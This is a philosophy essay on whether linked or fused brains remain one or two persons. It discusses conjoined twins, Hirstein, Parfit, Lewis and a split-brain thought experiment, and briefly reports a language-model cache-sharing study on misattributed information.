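The weakest point is the move from the third step to the fifth. Part of the pain might be located in early processing, or early processing might only cause it. Two people watching the same television share a cause of what they see, but nobody infers that they share an experience. Cochrane admits that he doesn't know how far back towards the sense organs consciousness extends, and says he isn't committed to its reaching the retina. But his conclusion depends on its extending back to the thalamus, at least for pain.

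His argument is also stronger for pain than for sight. Most processing of colour, shape and motion happens after the thalamus. In the strobe test, the twin whose eyes were covered had a response in her own visual areas, as we would expect if each girl built her own picture from a signal that had branched to both brains.

Neither reading makes the twins one subject. If each twin has her own copy of the experiences they seem to share, there are two separate sets of experiences. If they really do share some experiences but have many more of their own, they are like the aliens in Tiny Overlap, who are plausibly still two subjects.

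So two minds can exchange signals directly and remain two. The twins have never been apart, and they have had to agree on nearly every movement since they learned to crawl. If that much contact hasn't merged them, a similar link seems even less likely to merge two strangers. The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg told Dominus that callosotomy patients act as one person despite having a divided brain, whereas each twin acts as a whole although their brains are linked. A much larger connection could still merge two minds.

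### Having somebody else's experience

The philosopher William Hirstein thinks we could join brains so that one person has another's experience. In *Mindmelding* (Oxford University Press), he says the twins may not be an example, because the signal from one girl's eyes seems to divide early enough for each to have her own perception. He proposes dividing it later. One person's visual areas would produce a single conscious perception, and surgeons would connect those areas to the parts of both people's brains that react to what they see. One person might like the view and the other dislike it, but both would be reacting to the same experience.

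A critic can reply that a perception may become conscious only by interacting with the areas that use it. Each person's brain would then have its own interaction, so there would be two experiences with an unconscious stage in common. Cochrane answers that this confuses being aware of something with what one is aware of. As far as anyone can tell, the interaction consists of areas firing in step or stimulating each other, and nothing in that carries the look of red or the feel of a pain. So the look and the feel must be in the shared area, even if each person has her own awareness of them.

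This answer works only if the look of red can be located apart from anyone's awareness of it. Cochrane concedes that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely of combining information across a whole brain. So Hirstein's proposal is coherent only on some theories of consciousness, and we couldn't learn from surgery alone which theory is right.

Kang suspects that if experiences can be shared, the receiver can't tell from the experience alone whose it is. Neither twin has ever denied that such an experience was her own. When asked who gets the headache, Tatiana said, "Both of us." Kang thinks feeling the pain is enough to justify Tatiana's belief that she is in pain, but to conclude that Krista is too, she also needs to know that their pains normally occur together. If Tatiana learned that the link had become unreliable, she would still have reason to think that she was in pain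 herself, but would lose her reason to think that Krista was.

Hirstein expected in 2008 that people with joined brains would know which mental contents weren't their own, according to Xu's *Mine or Yours?* (2026). Xu looked for the same ability in linked copies of a language model. Each copy read a card giving it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. Xu then let one copy draw on the other's key-value cache, the internal record a model keeps of text it has processed. In every answer, the receiving copy correctly reported a surcharge mentioned only on the other card. It also gave the other copy's priority as its own in about half of its answers, although the cache included the owner's name.

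When Xu placed the cache before the receiver's own text instead of over the same positions, the error rate fell from 49 to 5 percent in one model, but only from 49 to 43 percent in another. Neither model made the error when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

None of this is evidence about experience, and the twins, after years of practice, mostly keep track of who is who. But it shows that information can cross a link without any indication of whose it was. Between strangers, that would be a serious problem, since someone who received another person's unlabeled memories would have false beliefs about her own past. It would matter much less to Anna. When her left half first gains access to a memory of watching the dog, the memory will presumably seem to be her own, which is correct if she was one person all morning.

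### When two people become one

Parfit's fusion case goes much further than any link between the twins. In his 1971 article, two people lose consciousness, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. That person can quasi-remember both lives, so no memories have to be lost. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, other things will be lost, because nobody can be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and not to go.

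Parfit supposes that compatible traits and plans survive. If one person likes the architect Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and means to visit Padua, the person who wakes up has both tastes and both plans. When two desires are incompatible, the stronger one survives in a weaker form, or both cancel out if they are equally strong. So a loyal Labour voter who fuses with an equally loyal Conservative becomes a floating voter. In *Reasons and Persons*, the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter", because one of them also loves Wagner and the other hates him.

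Parfit thinks regarding fusion as death is less absurd than regarding division as death, because division produces two people just like the original, whereas someone who has fused wakes up changed. But he adds that people often want to change their characters, and that only the very self-satisfied would call such a change death. He compares choosing a partner for fusion with choosing one for marriage. The comparison is a little too comforting, because a married couple is still two people, each of whom can refuse or leave.

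Parfit concluded that people who fuse neither clearly survive nor clearly fail to survive, because fusion can preserve more or less of what connects each of them to the person who wakes up.

By Parfit's own later measure, even strangers who fuse might keep a great deal. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 links, 7,000 are memories and 3,000 are desires, plans and traits. If every memory survives and 2,000 of each stranger's desires, plans and traits cancel out, each still has 8,000 links to the person who wakes up, easily enough for strong connectedness.

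The measure doesn't account for dilution. If you pour a glass of wine into a bath, no wine is lost, but you wouldn't say you still had a glass of wine. Similarly, the fused person has another 8,000 links to somebody else, so for each of the two people she came from, half of her links to the past are to the other.

Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, give more weight to speed. They discuss technology that might connect two people's brains, and suggest that a rapid and complete merger would be "a kind of death" for the earlier identities, while a gradual one might let both persist. This is plausible for strangers, because a gradual merger would give them time to get used to each other's memories and give up some of their plans. It would also leave each day strongly connected to the next, even if the final result were the same.

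Speed matters much less if the two were one mind a short time ago. Suppose each of Anna's halves has 10,000 links to Anna at breakfast, nearly all the same, and has added 50 of its own since nine. When they rejoin at noon, she has the 10,000 shared links and both sets of 50. Only about half a percent of this is new to each half, compared with 50 percent for the strangers. Although the signals return all at once, it would be very odd to call this a death when it is closer to remembering something you had forgotten you did.

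One of the halves might still have reason to dread being rejoined at noon. It will keep its memories, and the other half never disputed most of its wishes. But it will no longer be able to act on its own view without considering the other's, and it may lose some of its plans. Losing plans it cares about would be a real loss, but people lose plans in the same way whenever they learn something that changes their minds.

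After ten years apart, the halves would be somewhere between this and the strangers. If they were two people by then, they couldn't both be identical to the person who woke up. Parfit would say each could still have much of what matters.

### Lewis and a division that ends

According to lecture notes from NYU, David Lewis's view that people can share stages implies that one person can never go into a fission machine and come out as two. By the same reasoning, two people can never become one, but can only start to share stages.

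In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, Parfit (1976) objected that identity can't always coincide with the relation that matters, which comes in degrees and can hold between one person and several. The objection becomes harder to avoid when fusion follows division.

If each half of the physics candidate's mind has its own stages during the ten minutes, then on Lewis's view two people sat down at the desk. One includes the left-handed stream and the other includes the right-handed stream, and they share everything before and after. If the candidate does this again the next day, there are four people, because each stream on the first day can belong with either stream on the second. After ten exams there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, people, who all have the same thoughts whenever the candidate's mind is undivided.

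Lewis softens this by letting us count people who share a stage as one while they share it, so there is one person at lunch and two during each exam. Those are the numbers most people would want, but the count then doesn't depend on there being 1,024 people.

A different problem arises if survival comes in degrees. Suppose the halves rejoin after ten years, and the resulting person keeps 90 percent of what the left half valued and 60 percent of what the right half did. The left half then has more of what matters in survival. But if identity is all or nothing, and both halves' stages belong to people who include the later stages, both halves survive equally. Lewis allowed that stages could belong together as a person to a greater or lesser degree, which would restore the difference. Doing so, however, gives up the ordinary belief that a later person either is you or isn't, which he had set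 out to reconcile with Parfit's view.

### A link, a reconciliation and a decision

The twins remain two despite their link, while Parfit simply describes his fused person as one. Giving Anna's halves a real disagreement helps show what makes the difference. The screen on her right shows a message from her brother, who wants to borrow 5,000 dollars, and her left half decides to lend it. In a letter on her left, a cousin writes that her brother gambled away the last loan. Her right half reads the letter and decides to refuse. At half past ten, her left hand puts the chequebook in a drawer. Her left half can neither see nor feel this, and will remember sitting still from ten until eleven.

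Three conditions seem relevant to whether she is one again after noon: a working link, contents that can be reconciled, and one centre of decision.

The link has to carry enough information for each half's memories and reasons to affect what the other does. Without it, the halves might happen to agree, but only as two separate people can. The experiments on rats showed that the link needn't copy everything across.

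The memories are easier to reconcile than they seem. "I sat still" and "I put the chequebook away" would contradict each other if both described everything Anna did, but the left half knew only what it was aware of doing. The rejoined Anna can conclude that she moved her left hand and that half of her mind didn't notice, just as the exam candidate remembers doing each calculation while unaware of the other.

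The case would be harder if both halves had heard the phone, and one remembered it ringing before the clock struck ten while the other remembered it ringing after. One of those memories must be wrong, but a single person can also have two conflicting impressions of the same hour and not know which to trust.

The intentions conflict, since she can't both lend the money and refuse. Parfit's rule would weaken the stronger intention or leave her with neither. But people can also compare their reasons. The left half decided to lend without having read the cousin's letter, so the intentions don't have to cancel out. Once Anna has considered both messages, she may refuse. A conflict of values would be harder to settle. If ten years apart had left one half devoted to the brother and the other unable to forgive him, learning each other's reasons might change nothing.

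Suppose the signals return but each half still decides for its own hand. Both have read the letter and the message, yet the right hand opens the drawer and the left hand shuts it. Dominus saw something similar at a dinner, when Krista bit into a chicken finger and Tatiana burst into tears at the taste. Krista said it was yummy and tried to push the rest into her sister's mouth. Tatiana sobbed that she was getting out of there, though she couldn't leave without Krista. The twins seem to have shared the taste, but each still decided for herself what to do.

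| What happens to Anna | Link | Reconcilable contents | One centre of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The halves stay apart, and both decide to refuse | no | yes | no | two minds that agree |
| The signals return, but each half controls its own hand | yes | yes | no | shared information, two agents |
| The signals return after ten years of opposed loyalties | yes | only in part | yes | one agent, badly torn |
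| The signals return at noon, and she weighs both messages | yes | yes | yes | one agent, who decides about the loan |

The three conditions don't all bear on the same kind of unity. A person can be badly torn and still be one subject, but she needs to be able to consider both sides of the conflict together.

One subject doesn't strictly need one centre of decision either. Cochrane suggests that full conscious access to everything in another brain would produce a single consciousness, even if two processes were making the contents conscious. On the narrow definition, Anna would then be one subject with two wills controlling her hands, provided that she had all her experiences together. That is a strange result, and it would be reasonable to say her mind was still divided in an important way.

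An observer may struggle to tell two wills from one divided will, since a hesitant person may also open a drawer and shut it again. One sign is how the conflicting reasons interact. In a single agent, remembering the cousin's letter weakens the wish to lend before she moves. If there are two agents, each treats what the other will do as something to predict or prevent, even when it knows the other's reasons.

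Anna might also meet the conditions at different times. The signals return at noon, but she may not think of the chequebook until ten past, when she looks for it and remembers where her left hand put it. She may not decide about the loan until the evening. By then she could have been one subject for hours, with only what to tell her brother still unsettled.
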